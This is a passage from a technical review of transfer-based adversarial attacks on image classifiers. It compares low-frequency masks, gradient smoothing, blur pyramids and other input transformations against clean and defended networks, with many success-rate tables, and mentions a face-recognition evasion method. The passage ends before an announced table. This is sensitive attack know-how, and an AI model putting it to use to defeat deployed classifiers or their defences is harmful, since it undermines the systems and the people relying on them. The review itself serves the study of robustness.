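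The low-frequency mask did not improve transfer between clean models. One-step and ten-step untargeted attacks from Inception-v3 or the three clean surrogates fooled NASNet no more often with the mask than without it. When the attacker had NASNet's own weights, the mask made the attack less effective. In direct attacks on the defended network, the mask helped the one-step and targeted attacks but not the ten-step untargeted attack, which already succeeded consistently without it.

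Sharma and colleagues conclude that clean models share weaknesses at many frequencies, so restricting an attack to low frequencies discards usable perturbations. The defences had removed much of the weakness at higher frequencies but little at low ones. When the surrogates were adversarially trained and the perturbation was low-frequency, the defended targets were almost as easy to fool as NASNet. It remained unclear whether robustness to low-frequency perturbations is inherently difficult to achieve or whether the attacks used in training had produced too few of them.

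An appendix repeats the tests with a 7-by-7 Gaussian filter on the perturbation, and again with a perturbation shrunk and then enlarged by interpolation. Both show the same trends as the cosine mask, so the results do not depend on the mask's sharp cutoff. The tests don't identify a good standard deviation for the Gaussian filter. The appendix describes a smaller standard deviation as a stronger constraint, but a Gaussian filter normally smooths less when its standard deviation is smaller.

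The result on NASNet also does not hold for all clean models. In the translation-invariant experiments, gradient smoothing raised the momentum attack's success rate by 13 points when transferring from Inception-v3 to VGG-16. But *Season* reports that, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, gradient smoothing lowered average success on eight clean targets from 63.7% to 53.5%, and success on VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, from 77.4% to 64.7%.

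The effect of smoothing on transfer between clean models thus ranges from a clear gain to a clear loss. These experiments used different surrogates and possibly different kernels. *Season*'s method, which keeps the high-frequency part of the gradient, raised the smoothed attack's average to 69.0%. Some of the detail that smoothing discards was therefore probably useful, although the method also changes how the coarse and fine parts combine.

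### The same restriction on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, the low mask only reduced transfer. The target was a network trained with the method from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and the surrogates had the same architecture. The untargeted attacks ran for ten steps with a perturbation budget of 8.

| Components kept | Attack on the target itself | Adversarially trained surrogate | Clean surrogate |
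|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 24 × 24 | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 × 4 | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The target misclassifies 12.9% of unaltered images. Relative to that baseline, attacks from the clean surrogate had almost no effect, with or without the mask. Attacks from the adversarially trained surrogate did transfer, but their success rate fell from 38.1% to 20.0% as the mask tightened.

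Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference from ImageNet to image size, since a 32-pixel image has room for only a narrow range of frequencies. But the defences also differ, because the CIFAR-10 target was trained on iterative attacks, while ensemble adversarial training uses one-step perturbations. The experiment therefore does not show whether the larger images or the weaker training made the ImageNet defences vulnerable to coarse perturbations.

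Later evidence suggests that image size is not the whole explanation. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which frequencies of a perturbation most affect a model's output. These were high frequencies for models trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, and low to middle frequencies for ImageNet models. The pattern was similar when they trained on shrunken ImageNet photographs and when they replaced ResNet-18 with VGG-16. They concluded that the dataset determines which frequencies matter.

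Another of their experiments randomly removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images. Accuracy on normal images fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. ImageNet classifiers evidently depend much more on coarse structure, so a coarse perturbation can disrupt more of what they rely on.

### The conflict with the 2018 contest

In the mask experiments, targeted attacks did not transfer to the defended models, even with the low-frequency mask. In the 2018 contest entry by Sharma and colleagues, however, gradient smoothing raised targeted success on NASNet from 0.12% to 29.6%. Yash Sharma led both projects, and both used attacks with momentum, ten steps and a perturbation budget of 32.

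| | 2018 contest entry | 2019 mask experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Filter acts on | the gradient | the perturbation |
| Surrogates | one clean and four adversarially trained | one or three, all clean or all adversarially trained |
| Target with no network among the surrogates | NASNet, a clean model | a defended network, alone or behind a filter |
| Targeted transfer to it with smoothing | 29.6% | none |

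Overlap between surrogates and targets explains part of the conflict. The contest surrogates overlapped with the networks inside the denoiser and the randomised defence. The grey-box mask experiments had the same kind of overlap, and there the low mask worked for targeted attacks too. The contrast between NASNet in 2018 and the separate defended network in 2019 remains. One possible reason is that the clean network was the easier target.

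The type of surrogate also affects transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared clean and adversarially trained surrogates using untargeted attacks with a budget of 16 and no spatial smoothing. Switching from clean to adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy on the attacked images from 32.9% to 26.6% for clean targets and from 48.1% to 13.2% for adversarially trained targets. These are averages over four surrogates and eight larger targets of each type, including convolutional networks and transformers.

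Adversarially trained surrogates produce more transferable perturbations, even against clean targets, but they are not enough for targeted transfer. Without smoothing, the contest attack used the same five surrogates and almost never produced the chosen label on NASNet. In the mask experiments, three adversarially trained surrogates combined with a low-frequency restriction also failed to produce targeted transfer to the defended targets.

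The number of surrogates could also matter. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that the attack's loss on unseen models falls exponentially as the attacker adds surrogates. With only a few surrogates, success depended heavily on which ones the attacker chose. Going from three to five surrogates therefore probably helped, but the choice of networks may have mattered as much as their number. The ensemble was not enough by itself, since the unsmoothed attack had a near-zero result.

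The third possible explanation is where the filter acts. Unlike the mask, gradient smoothing lets the attack use the full budget, and the sign step restores some fine detail, as Maiya and colleagues also note for their gradient-filtering attack. If targeted transfer to NASNet requires the extra strength or some of that detail, masking would prevent the transfer.

Targeted attacks restricted to low frequencies can still transfer. *LFAA* (2023) trains a generator to add targeted perturbations to the low-frequency part of an image, and the resulting images transfer to several unseen models. But the generator learns from many images before the attack, whereas the momentum attack takes ten steps on each image.

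Researchers have tested two of these explanations, the surrogate's training and the number of surrogates, in separate experiments without smoothing. None of these studies compares gradient smoothing with perturbation smoothing in a targeted attack using the same surrogates and targets. The most useful missing experiment would compare the two methods on the contest's five surrogates, with NASNet and a separate defended network as targets.

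### High or low frequencies?

Later studies disagree about at which frequencies models are vulnerable, partly because they measure different things. In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) consider it still unclear whether an attack should rely on particular frequencies. They instead build perturbations from Gabor functions, short patches of wave that each have a position, direction and frequency. They limit a weighted sum of the patches' energies rather than the change to each pixel, and they do not select a frequency band in advance. They report better transfer than attacks in pixel space or with ordinary frequency transforms.

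Direct attacks on a recent vision-language model succeeded about equally often with low and high frequencies. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images, with a budget of 8. The success rate was 79.0% with low frequencies only, 82.3% with high frequencies only and 81.3% with no restriction. The two bands differ by 13 of the 400 test images, which could easily be chance.

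Wani and colleagues did not test transfer, so their result does not contradict the mask experiments. A model can be weak at both high and low frequencies but share only one of those weaknesses with another model. To predict whether smoothing will help, an attacker needs to know which weaknesses the two models share.

Some recent work argues that high frequencies help transfer. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites evidence that convolutional networks rely on fine detail for accuracy and are sensitive to changes in it, and criticises earlier attacks for concentrating on low frequencies. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion* (2025) amplifies selected frequencies to make the surrogate's input more varied, and reports high success against defended targets. However, varying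 the input's frequencies need not produce a high-frequency perturbation, so the method's perturbations may still transfer mainly through coarse structure.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) supports the opposite preference, for low frequencies. The attack changes an image's compressed representation in a generative model, whose decoder produces the altered image. The resulting perturbations transfer well across architectures and have most of their energy at very low frequencies, while competing pixel-space attacks have more energy in fine detail. The decoder also gives the perturbation a structure that a simple blur does not, so the comparison does not show that frequency alone causes the gain.

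*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) used wavelets, which split an image repeatedly into coarse and fine parts. Across four convolutional networks and three datasets, the perturbations mainly affected the finer part of the coarse bands. These are middle frequencies, which further complicate the division between low and high. Removing much of this part would take a strong blur, since a mild one would leave it largely intact.

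The dataset accounts for some of the disagreement. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) trained models to use only certain frequency ranges and then attacked them. With the same constraint, accuracy under attack differed by up to 41 points between datasets. Given this and Maiya and colleagues' results, small-image experiments are a poor guide to how a blur will behave on full-size photographs.

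### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Several studies find that vision transformers rely less on fine detail than convolutional networks do. *Season* measured the ratio of high- to low-frequency energy in the gradients of two clean ImageNet models. The ratio was 1.75 for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 0.88 for ViT-B/16, a transformer.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, passed finished adversarial images through low-pass filters of different widths. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks were nearly as accurate on adversarial images as on ordinary ones when the filter kept only low frequencies. As the filter let through higher frequencies, accuracy on the adversarial images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. Transformers already showed an accuracy gap of 10 to 20 points at low frequencies,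 and adversarially trained convolutional networks showed a gap at low and middle frequencies.

The last result matches the low-frequency weakness of defended models in the mask experiments. But Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and they attacked each model directly. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) includes a frequency analysis on full ImageNet. In that analysis, a clean ViT-B/16 relied more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 did. It also relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, so the dataset affects which frequencies transformers use too.

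*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) computed ordinary perturbations on each model and then kept only their low- or high-frequency part. The table gives ImageNet accuracy with a budget of about 2.6 levels.

| Model | Type | Unaltered images | Low-frequency part added | High-frequency part added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% |
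| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 79.2% | 50.2% | 47.5% |
| ViT-B/16-Res | transformer on ResNet features | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | transformer that first merges neighbouring patches | 80.1% | 75.8% | 3.1% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | convolutional | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% |
| ConvNeXt-S | convolutional | 82.7% | 76.4% | 6.8% |

The plain transformers withstood the high-frequency part far better than the convolutional networks. Adding convolutional features or merging patches removed that advantage, so "transformer" is too broad a category for predicting the effect of a blur.

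The two perturbation columns don't compare the frequencies fairly, because the low-frequency filter kept only about 2% of the components and the high-frequency filter kept more than 70%. The 2019 masks kept equal numbers. Shao and colleagues also filtered the perturbation after the attack, so a low score for one part reflects how an ordinary attack's strength is distributed across frequencies, not how much damage an attack designed for that band could do.

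*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2022) addressed that limitation by optimising the perturbation within each band. The attack changes the phase of the waves that make up the image, which determines where their peaks and troughs lie. On ResNet-50, an attack restricted to the highest frequencies was stronger than an unrestricted attack across the whole spectrum. On ViT-B, the high-frequency attack was the weakest. The unrestricted attack was the strongest and made most of its changes at low to middle frequencies.

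Training matters as well as architecture. DeiT-S, a transformer that learned partly from a convolutional teacher, behaved more like ResNet than like the other transformers. A version trained without the teacher was more vulnerable to the phase attack, as ViT-B was.

In *Season*, gradient smoothing did not improve transfer from ResNet-50, a convolutional surrogate, to either of two transformers. Success stayed at 29.3% on ViT-B/16 and fell from 45.7% to 31.6% on Swin-T. Smoothing may remove fine detail that ViT-B/16 largely ignores, but the coarse part of ResNet-50's gradient that remains is not necessarily effective against the transformer.

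Shao and colleagues found in one-step tests that perturbations computed on transformers fooled convolutional networks more often than the reverse. They suggest that a transformer's gradient contains less of the fine detail specific to one model. If so, using a transformer as the surrogate already provides some of the benefit intended from smoothing.

### Visible perturbations and equal budgets

Restricting perturbations to low frequencies can make them easier to see, a drawback that success rates don't measure. In their mask experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations with a budget of 16 were visible when the mask kept 128 × 128 components or fewer, although the subject of each photograph remained recognisable. Unrestricted perturbations with the same budget were imperceptible in their examples.

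Maiya and colleagues describe low-frequency perturbations on larger images as imperceptible, but they used a budget of 4 levels. A coarse change that small can escape notice even though one of 16 levels is noticeable.

The usual budget limits the change to each pixel, regardless of how the changes are arranged. Suppose one perturbation raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by 16 levels in a checkerboard, and another raises and lowers broad patches by 16. Both have the same largest change and mean squared error. From a normal viewing distance, the checkerboard tends to blend into an even tone, while the patches can look like stains or shadows.

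Comparisons at an equal budget are therefore biased towards low-frequency attacks if the attacker also has to avoid notice. The mask experiments gave coarse and fine perturbations the same pixel limit. They still show that coarse perturbations get past defences that stop fine ones, but not that coarse perturbations would do better if both had to be equally hard to see. The attacker might have to lower a smoothed attack's budget to hide it, which would give up some of its advantage.

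Image-quality measures partly solve this problem. Kim and colleagues first compared attacks at equal peak signal-to-noise ratio, which depends only on the mean squared error and so, like the pixel budget, ignores how visible the changes are to people. They then repeated the comparison with three measures designed to follow human perception more closely, and the main differences between transformers and convolutional networks remained. This strengthens their finding about architectures, but they attacked each model directly and so did not test transfer. *Latent Transfer Attack* comes closer to addressing visibility in transfer attacks by plotting transfer success against how often people failed to detect the altered images.

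Input blur and gradient smoothing should produce less visible perturbations than the mask does, because they leave fine detail in the finished perturbation. A larger share of coarse change makes a perturbation easier to see. A fair test would compare the attacks at equal visibility as well as at equal perturbation budget.

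## Blurring compared with other input transformations

Blur is one of dozens of transformations an attacker can apply to the surrogate's input. The most direct recent test of blur is the segmented Gaussian pyramid, a multi-scale attack by Guo and colleagues. At every step, the attack combines the gradient at the sharp image with gradients at six blurred, shrunken copies.

### The segmented Gaussian pyramid

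Each layer of the pyramid below the sharp image holds three copies: one with half the rows, one with half the columns and one with half of both. For a picture 299 pixels on a side, the smallest copy is 150 pixels on a side in the second layer and 75 in the third. With $m$ layers, counting the sharp image as the first, the averaged gradient that enters the momentum formula is

$$\bar g_t=\frac{1}{3m-2}\Big(\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv},y)+\sum_{i=2}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\nabla_x J\big(R(T_{ij}x_t^{adv}),y\big)\Big),$$

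where $T_{ij}$ filters and shrinks the image to version $j$ of layer $i$, and $R$ enlarges it again. Three layers take seven gradients per step.

Enlarging a copy restores its size but not the detail it lost. The six copies therefore show the same scene in nearly the same position, with less detail in one direction or both. By the third layer, the two rounds of filtering amount to a Gaussian with a sigma of about 2.2 pixels on the original image.

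The kernel removes one-pixel stripes, so only the sharp image's gradient can contribute them to the average, and that gradient has a seventh of the weight. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the gradient had a coarse part of 0.3 and an alternating part of 1. If all seven gradients had the same coarse part, averaging would shrink the alternating part to 0.14, and every pixel would follow the coarse part. The attacker thus gets much of the effect of a strong filter, while the surrogate still receives one photograph that it can easily classify.

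### Results against seven defences

Guo and colleagues added each transformation to a ten-step momentum attack with a maximum perturbation of 16. They attacked three networks with ensemble adversarial training, the top three defences of the 2017 contest, and the neural representation purifier, a trained network that cleans the image before classification.

The comparison also covers three methods besides random resizing and gradient smoothing. Brightness scaling averages gradients over five copies of the image, each half as bright as the last. Admix does the same after blending in a faint photograph from another class. The spectrum attack, published in 2022, adds Gaussian noise and randomly rescales the amplitudes of the image's cosine waves before each gradient is computed. It varies the frequencies that the surrogate receives, whereas a blur removes the high ones. The table gives average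 success on the seven targets.

| Transformation | From Inception-v3 | From Inception-v4 | From Inception-ResNet-v2 | From ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing | 13.0% | 15.4% | 22.2% | 27.8% |
| Gradient smoothing | 17.0% | 20.3% | 24.7% | 28.5% |
| Brightness scaling | 22.9% | 35.3% | 43.0% | 32.6% |
| Admix | 28.5% | 39.9% | 47.2% | 36.6% |
| Spectrum attack | 29.1% | 36.0% | 47.3% | 44.8% |
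| Segmented Gaussian pyramid | 32.8% | 41.1% | 54.8% | 47.1% |

The pyramid had the highest average from every surrogate, though from Inception-v4 it led Admix by only 1.2 points. Its clearest advantage was against the guided denoiser, which it fooled on 28.8% of images from Inception-v3, compared with 14.5% for the spectrum attack. Plain gradient smoothing, which used a single gradient per step, also beat the spectrum attack there, at 16.9%. One would expect these results if the denoiser mainly removes fine detail.

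Guo and colleagues' comparison probably overstates the pyramid's lead over gradient smoothing because they used a small kernel for the smoothing. Their kernel was 7 by 7, while the 2019 translation-invariant experiments used 15 by 15 against defended targets. On the six defences that appear in both studies, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, gradient smoothing averaged 17% with the small kernel and 29% with the large one, and the pyramid averaged 33%. The two studies may have used different photographs, but the pyramid's lead over well-tuned gradient smoothing is probably closer to 4 points than to 16.

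Guo and colleagues also varied the number of layers from one to eight, using the three adversarially trained networks as targets. Success peaked at about three layers and then levelled off. With eight layers, the smallest copy is only three pixels on a side, so the surrogate can't recognise anything in it. Gradients that pass back through so much averaging are probably small, which would explain why these copies add computing time but barely reduce success.

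On its own, gradient smoothing beat random resizing by 4 points with Inception-v3 as the source model. When added to the pyramid, however, smoothing raised the average from 32.8% to 37.8%, while resizing raised it to 46.0%. Neither addition needs extra gradients. These results suggest that gradient smoothing repeats part of what the pyramid does, while resizing adds something new. The pyramid did best, at 74.1%, when combined with an attack that cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them.

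### How much comes from the extra gradients

The pyramid computes seven gradients per step, while random resizing and gradient smoothing compute one each. Brightness scaling computes five, and Yun and colleagues count 15 for Admix. The number of gradients therefore can't explain the pyramid's lead over Admix, but it may explain much of its lead over the single-gradient methods.

In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared five input transformations, using the same number of random copies per step for each. Random resizing, the oldest of the five, always transferred best, and small random shifts often came second. Admix, the newest, transferred poorly, although earlier papers had ranked it well above resizing. Every method improved as the number of copies rose from one to five to 20.

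In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, random resizing averaged 49.6% across 13 models, and a variant that averages gradients over several resized copies reached 68.1%. Guo and colleagues did not test that variant, which would have been a fairer comparison for the pyramid.

They also did not run the pyramid without its filter, or with the filter but without shrinking. Shrinking and enlarging also remove detail, so such runs might differ less than expected. A more useful control would replace the six copies with six equally blurred ones, to show whether the attack needs several levels of detail or only less detail. All seven targets were defended, so the experiments do not show whether the pyramid helps against clean models, where gradient smoothing has given mixed results.

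### Blur among 46 augmentations

Yun and colleagues, who proved the smoothness theorem for noise averaging, collected 46 augmentations from research on training image classifiers. Thirteen were kernel filters, including Gaussian, median and motion blur. They first added ten of the 46, one at a time, to a standard combination of random resizing, brightness scaling and gradient smoothing.

Attacks crafted on Inception-v3 with the standard combination succeeded on 81.8% of attempts against the other ImageNet models. Turning the image grey raised this to 87.0%, the best of the ten results. Sharpening, the only kernel filter in this test, lowered it to 80.1%. Sharpening exaggerates fine detail, so the drop is consistent with the argument for blurring, but it is small, and Yun and colleagues give no separate score for blur.

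They then tried all 128 combinations of seven components, counting the standard combination as one component. Adding a component almost always raised transfer or left it unchanged. The exceptions were sharpening and redrawing the photograph in the style of a Picasso self-portrait, which sometimes reduced it. The best combination used every component except the Picasso style.

A genetic search over the full set of augmentations started from random combinations, kept the more successful ones and recombined them. The winning combination had 33 components, including Gaussian blur, four other blurs and Gaussian noise.

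| Attack | Clean targets | Adversarially trained targets | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard combination | 82.1% | 77.4% | 5 |
| Standard combination with grey images | 86.2% | 83.1% | 10 |
| Best of the 128 combinations | 89.6% | 85.3% | 30 |
| 33 components from the genetic search | 92.6% | 91.8% | 165 |

Blur's inclusion in the winning set is weak evidence that it helps. The search began by including each component with a probability of 55%, so some of the 33 in the set may be there by chance. The set includes CutMix, which pastes part of another picture into the image, even though CutMix had cut the standard combination's success to 54.0%. It also omits greyscale, the best single addition. Removing Gaussian blur from the set and measuring the change would have shown whether it helps.

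The large number of gradients does not fully explain the result either. An attack that used a random sample of 30 of the 165 copies at each step transferred about as well and ran seven times faster. Once there are a few dozen copies, their variety seems to matter more than their number.

Another of their tests supports the way the pyramid uses blur. When Yun and colleagues applied the augmentations one after another to the same copy, the average success rate was 26.1%, compared with 88.9% when they applied each to a separate copy and averaged the gradients. The surrogate correctly classified 21.0% of the images with stacked augmentations and 82.4% of those with a single augmentation. A blur that is harmless on its own could therefore weaken the attack when stacked on other distortions.

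### Blurring inside the surrogate

*Blurred-Dilated Method for Adversarial Attacks* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) moves the blur from the image into the surrogate network. A convolutional network turns the image into grids of internal responses, called feature maps, and shrinks them several times before the output. An ordinary layer shrinks a map by skipping every second position or by pooling neighbouring values, both of which discard detail. Deng and colleagues argue that different architectures discard different detail, which makes the surrogate's gradient a poor guide to other models.

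They change the surrogate in three steps:

- In the early layers, the modified network computes every position, smooths the map with a 4-by-4 Gaussian kernel, and only then keeps every second position.
- In the later layers, it stops shrinking the maps. For ResNet-50, they stay at 28 by 28 positions.
- Without shrinking, later layers would respond to a smaller area of the photograph. The network compensates with dilated convolutions, whose weights sit further apart.

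Deng and colleagues then fine-tune the network on ImageNet to restore its accuracy. The attacker runs an ordinary momentum attack on the result.

The photograph stays sharp in this method, and the first layer can still respond to single pixels, so the method does not confine the perturbation to low frequencies. Its stated aim is to preserve more of the image's detail. Another explanation is that skipping positions makes the gradient depend on the exact alignment of the pixel grid, and smoothing first reduces that dependence. This would fit the earlier finding that iterative perturbations can fail after a one-pixel shift.

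The gains are large. The table gives average success on seven clean convolutional networks, excluding the surrogate.

| Budget | Ordinary ResNet-50 as surrogate | Modified ResNet-50 as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 68.9% | 95.3% |
| 8 | 48.0% | 83.6% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 56.8% |

Three other surrogates improved by 12 to 21 points at a budget of 16. The gains were only about 2 to 5 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Networks for such small images shrink their feature maps fewer times, so the method has less to correct.

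Deng and colleagues also tested the components separately on ResNet-50. Average success was 85.4% with the internal blur but no dilated convolutions, and 69.9%, barely above the ordinary surrogate, with dilated convolutions but no blur. The blur therefore provides most of the gain. The full method scored 91.0% in this test and 95.3% in the main one, apparently under the same settings, so differences of a few points deserve little weight.

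Internal blur thus improved transfer between clean models far more reliably than gradient smoothing has. However, it requires a round of training, and Deng and colleagues did not test it against transformers or defended networks.

### Where gradient smoothing ranks

Wang and colleagues compared 19 input transformations under the same conditions, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps. Gradient smoothing came last, with an average success rate of 38.8% across 13 models, including the surrogate. This was only half a point above the momentum attack without any transformation. The spectrum attack averaged 68.7%. The best transformation, which applies many operations and random perturbations to the adversarial image, averaged 91.2%.

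The average hides an uneven result:

| Target | Momentum | With gradient smoothing | With random resizing | With the spectrum attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three clean convolutional networks | 49.6% | 47.9% | 64.8% | 86.1% |
| Four clean transformers | 22.8% | 18.5% | 40.5% | 67.8% |
| Guided denoiser | 17.9% | 25.4% | 42.0% | 72.9% |
| Randomised smoothing | 27.4% | 32.5% | 28.8% | 36.5% |
| DiffPure | 13.3% | 32.3% | 19.9% | 35.0% |

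Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. DiffPure adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Against DiffPure, gradient smoothing more than doubled the momentum attack's success and ranked tenth of the 19 transformations. It came close to the spectrum attack against this defence, although it trailed by 49 points on clean transformers.

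The patch-wise iterative method, a related attack, shows a similar pattern. When a pixel reaches its limit, the method uses a kernel to pass the excess change to neighbouring pixels. It succeeded 38.3% of the time against DiffPure, more than the spectrum attack, but averaged only about 20% on the four transformers. Attacks that spread changes across neighbouring pixels seem to work against defences that remove fine noise, but to help little against transformers.

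### Real shifts and the Gaussian kernel

Zhao and colleagues' evaluation of 23 attacks appears to rank the translation-invariant attack much higher, but their version shifted the image at random by up to two pixels and averaged the gradients from five copies instead of using a Gaussian kernel. Their result therefore tests whether the kernel can substitute for shifts. Both studies used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16.

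| Target | Before real shifts | With real shifts | Before the kernel | With the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 43.6% | 63.0% | 37.4% | 38.9% |
| VGG-19 (shifts) or VGG-16 (kernel) | 72.7% | 96.1% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Vision transformer | 21.2% | 34.5% | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| DiffPure | 13.1% | 16.1% | 13.3% | 32.3% |

Actually shifting the input greatly improved transfer to clean models but hardly helped against DiffPure, whereas the kernel greatly improved transfer against DiffPure but hardly helped on clean models. The starting attacks differ because Zhao and colleagues used 50 steps without momentum, and some of the gain from shifting must come from using five gradients. But extra gradients would not explain why the kernel was so much better against DiffPure. The results support the earlier mathematical objection that the kernel removes more than an average over shifts would.

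The two versions may also differ in visibility. Zhao and colleagues measured this with LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two images look. The plain iterative attack scored 0.175 and real shifts scored 0.178. Zhou and colleagues' attack, which rewards smooth perturbations, scored 0.314. Momentum alone raised the score to 0.290. It also doubled the mean squared change within the same budget, as Dong and colleagues had suspected.

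### A filter that stops smooth perturbations

Smooth perturbations lose their advantage against the neural representation purifier, a filter that was trained on such perturbations and removes them well. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the plain iterative attack still succeeded on 78.9% of images after purification, compared with 40.9% for Zhou and colleagues' attack and 2% to 36% for attacks that use trained generators, whose perturbations are also smooth. DiffPure, by contrast, stopped most fine perturbations but let through up to 62% of those from generators.

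The results for blurring and gradient smoothing fit this pattern. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, gradient smoothing lowered success against the purifier from 58.5% to 56.6%. Guo and colleagues tested seven defences with adversarial examples made on Inception-v3, and the pyramid did worse than the spectrum attack only against the purifier. Yun and colleagues' 33-component attack, which includes five blurs, succeeded against the purifier 55.8% of the time, while their smaller combination without blur succeeded 65.3% of the time. Those two attacks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

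Smoothing therefore works well against a target that filters its input only when the filter removes fine detail. If the defence has learned to remove coarse patterns, it removes smooth perturbations just as a blur removes fine ones.

### Stronger adversarially trained models

Most of the defended networks in this literature date from 2017 or 2018, and their developers trained them on one-step perturbations. Networks trained on iterative attacks are much harder to fool. One such network in Zhao and colleagues' study misclassified 22.2% of unaltered photographs. With a budget of 16, its error rate was 22.1% under the plain iterative attack and 22.9% under either random resizing or real shifts. Attacks that succeeded on more than 95% of images against VGG-19 had almost no effect on this network.

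In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 attacks against a set of defences from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. They used a budget of 4 and counted only images on which the attack changed the model's prediction. One of the strongest transfer attacks, which uses several slightly retrained versions of its surrogate, succeeded 87.39% of the time against an ordinary model and 2.17% of the time against an adversarially trained model from 2020. They found that simple adversarial training stopped most of the attacks and that newer defences brought diminishing returns.

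Wang and colleagues' later benchmark allowed a budget of 16 and included an adversarially trained target. Against that target, the plain iterative attack produced an error rate of 39.7%, though the model would probably make most of those errors without an attack. Momentum raised the rate to 40.6%, gradient smoothing to 41.7% and the spectrum attack to 46.0%. The best of the 19 transformations reached 60.9%, so adversarially trained models can be attacked this way, but smoothing helps very little. Targeted attacks do even worse. A learned mix of transformations produced the chosen label on 80.5% of images against VGG-16 but on only 0.2% against the adversarially trained model.

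Changing the surrogate helps more than smoothing does. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, switching to an adversarially trained surrogate raised the resistant network's error rate from about 22% to 62.0% but slightly lowered success on two of the three clean convolutional targets, so the attacker has to match the surrogate to the target. Djilani and colleagues report an average gain of 6.49 points from robust surrogates across their attacks and targets. In the 2025 experiments described earlier, Awad and colleagues found a much larger gain at a budget of 16.

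In Wang and colleagues' tests, an attacker who fine-tuned the surrogate to bring its gradients closer to those of the image distribution reached 70.8% on the adversarially trained target, more than any input transformation. Guo and colleagues used only ordinary surrogates and no targets trained on iterative attacks, so their results do not show whether input blur would further help an attacker who already has a robust surrogate.

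## Experiments that vary the strength of the filter

Most of the comparisons so far test one strength of smoothing against none. A few studies vary the strength and measure how transfer changes. They filter different things, so their sigma values aren't directly comparable, but several show the strength at which a particular kind of smoothing stops helping.

### Input blur between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels

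Guesmi and Shafique ran the test that comes closest to isolating input blur. They crafted ten-step attacks with a budget of 16 on four surrogate transformers, blurring the image at each step with a 3-by-3 kernel, and tested sigma values from 0.5 to 0.8. The targets were eight transformers, four normally trained convolutional networks and three adversarially trained ones. The table shows their results averaged over the four surrogates, along with how much of a one-pixel stripe pattern each kernel keeps. The transformer figures are somewhat high because they include the surrogate itself, which the attack almost always fools.

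| Sigma | Stripes kept | Clean transformers, including the surrogate | Clean convolutional networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 86.1% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 86.9% | 74.4% | 52.6% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 86.5% | 75.1% | 55.4% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 87.1% | 75.0% | 57.4% |

Success on the adversarially trained networks rose by 10 points and was still rising at the end. On clean convolutional networks it levelled off at about 0.7. The average for transformers doesn't show that success fell by 0.3 to 2 points with three of the surrogates but rose by 7 points with the fourth, Visformer-S, which combines convolution with attention. Blurring therefore seems to help most when the attack transfers between different kinds of network, as one would expect if transformers share some fine detail with each other.

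The attack also rescales gradients inside the transformer, and Guesmi and Shafique did not run the sweep without the rescaling. They give no success rate for a sigma of zero, so the table shows the effect of strengthening the blur but not of adding it.

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) compared attacks on face recognition computed with and without smoothing, but did not vary its strength. The attack alters people's photographs so that a recognition system cannot match them to new pictures of the same person. At each step, it pushes the network's internal description of the altered photograph away from that of the original, and does the same for a blurred copy of the altered photograph. When the recognition systems applied a Gaussian blur to their inputs as a defence, attacks computed with smoothing still worked, while those computed without it failed. The defence did not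 reduce the systems' accuracy when they could list 50 candidates for each face, but it did when they had to name one. The attack results agree with the earlier argument that input blur suits a target that filters its input.

### How kernel size limits sigma

Studies of smoothing report sigma, kernel size or both, which together determine the amount of blur. In one dimension, a Gaussian has 99.7% of its weight within three sigma of the centre, so enlarging a kernel beyond that only adds weights close to zero. A smaller kernel cuts off part of the curve and blurs less than a full Gaussian with the same sigma. The table gives the actual standard deviation of the weights, in pixels.

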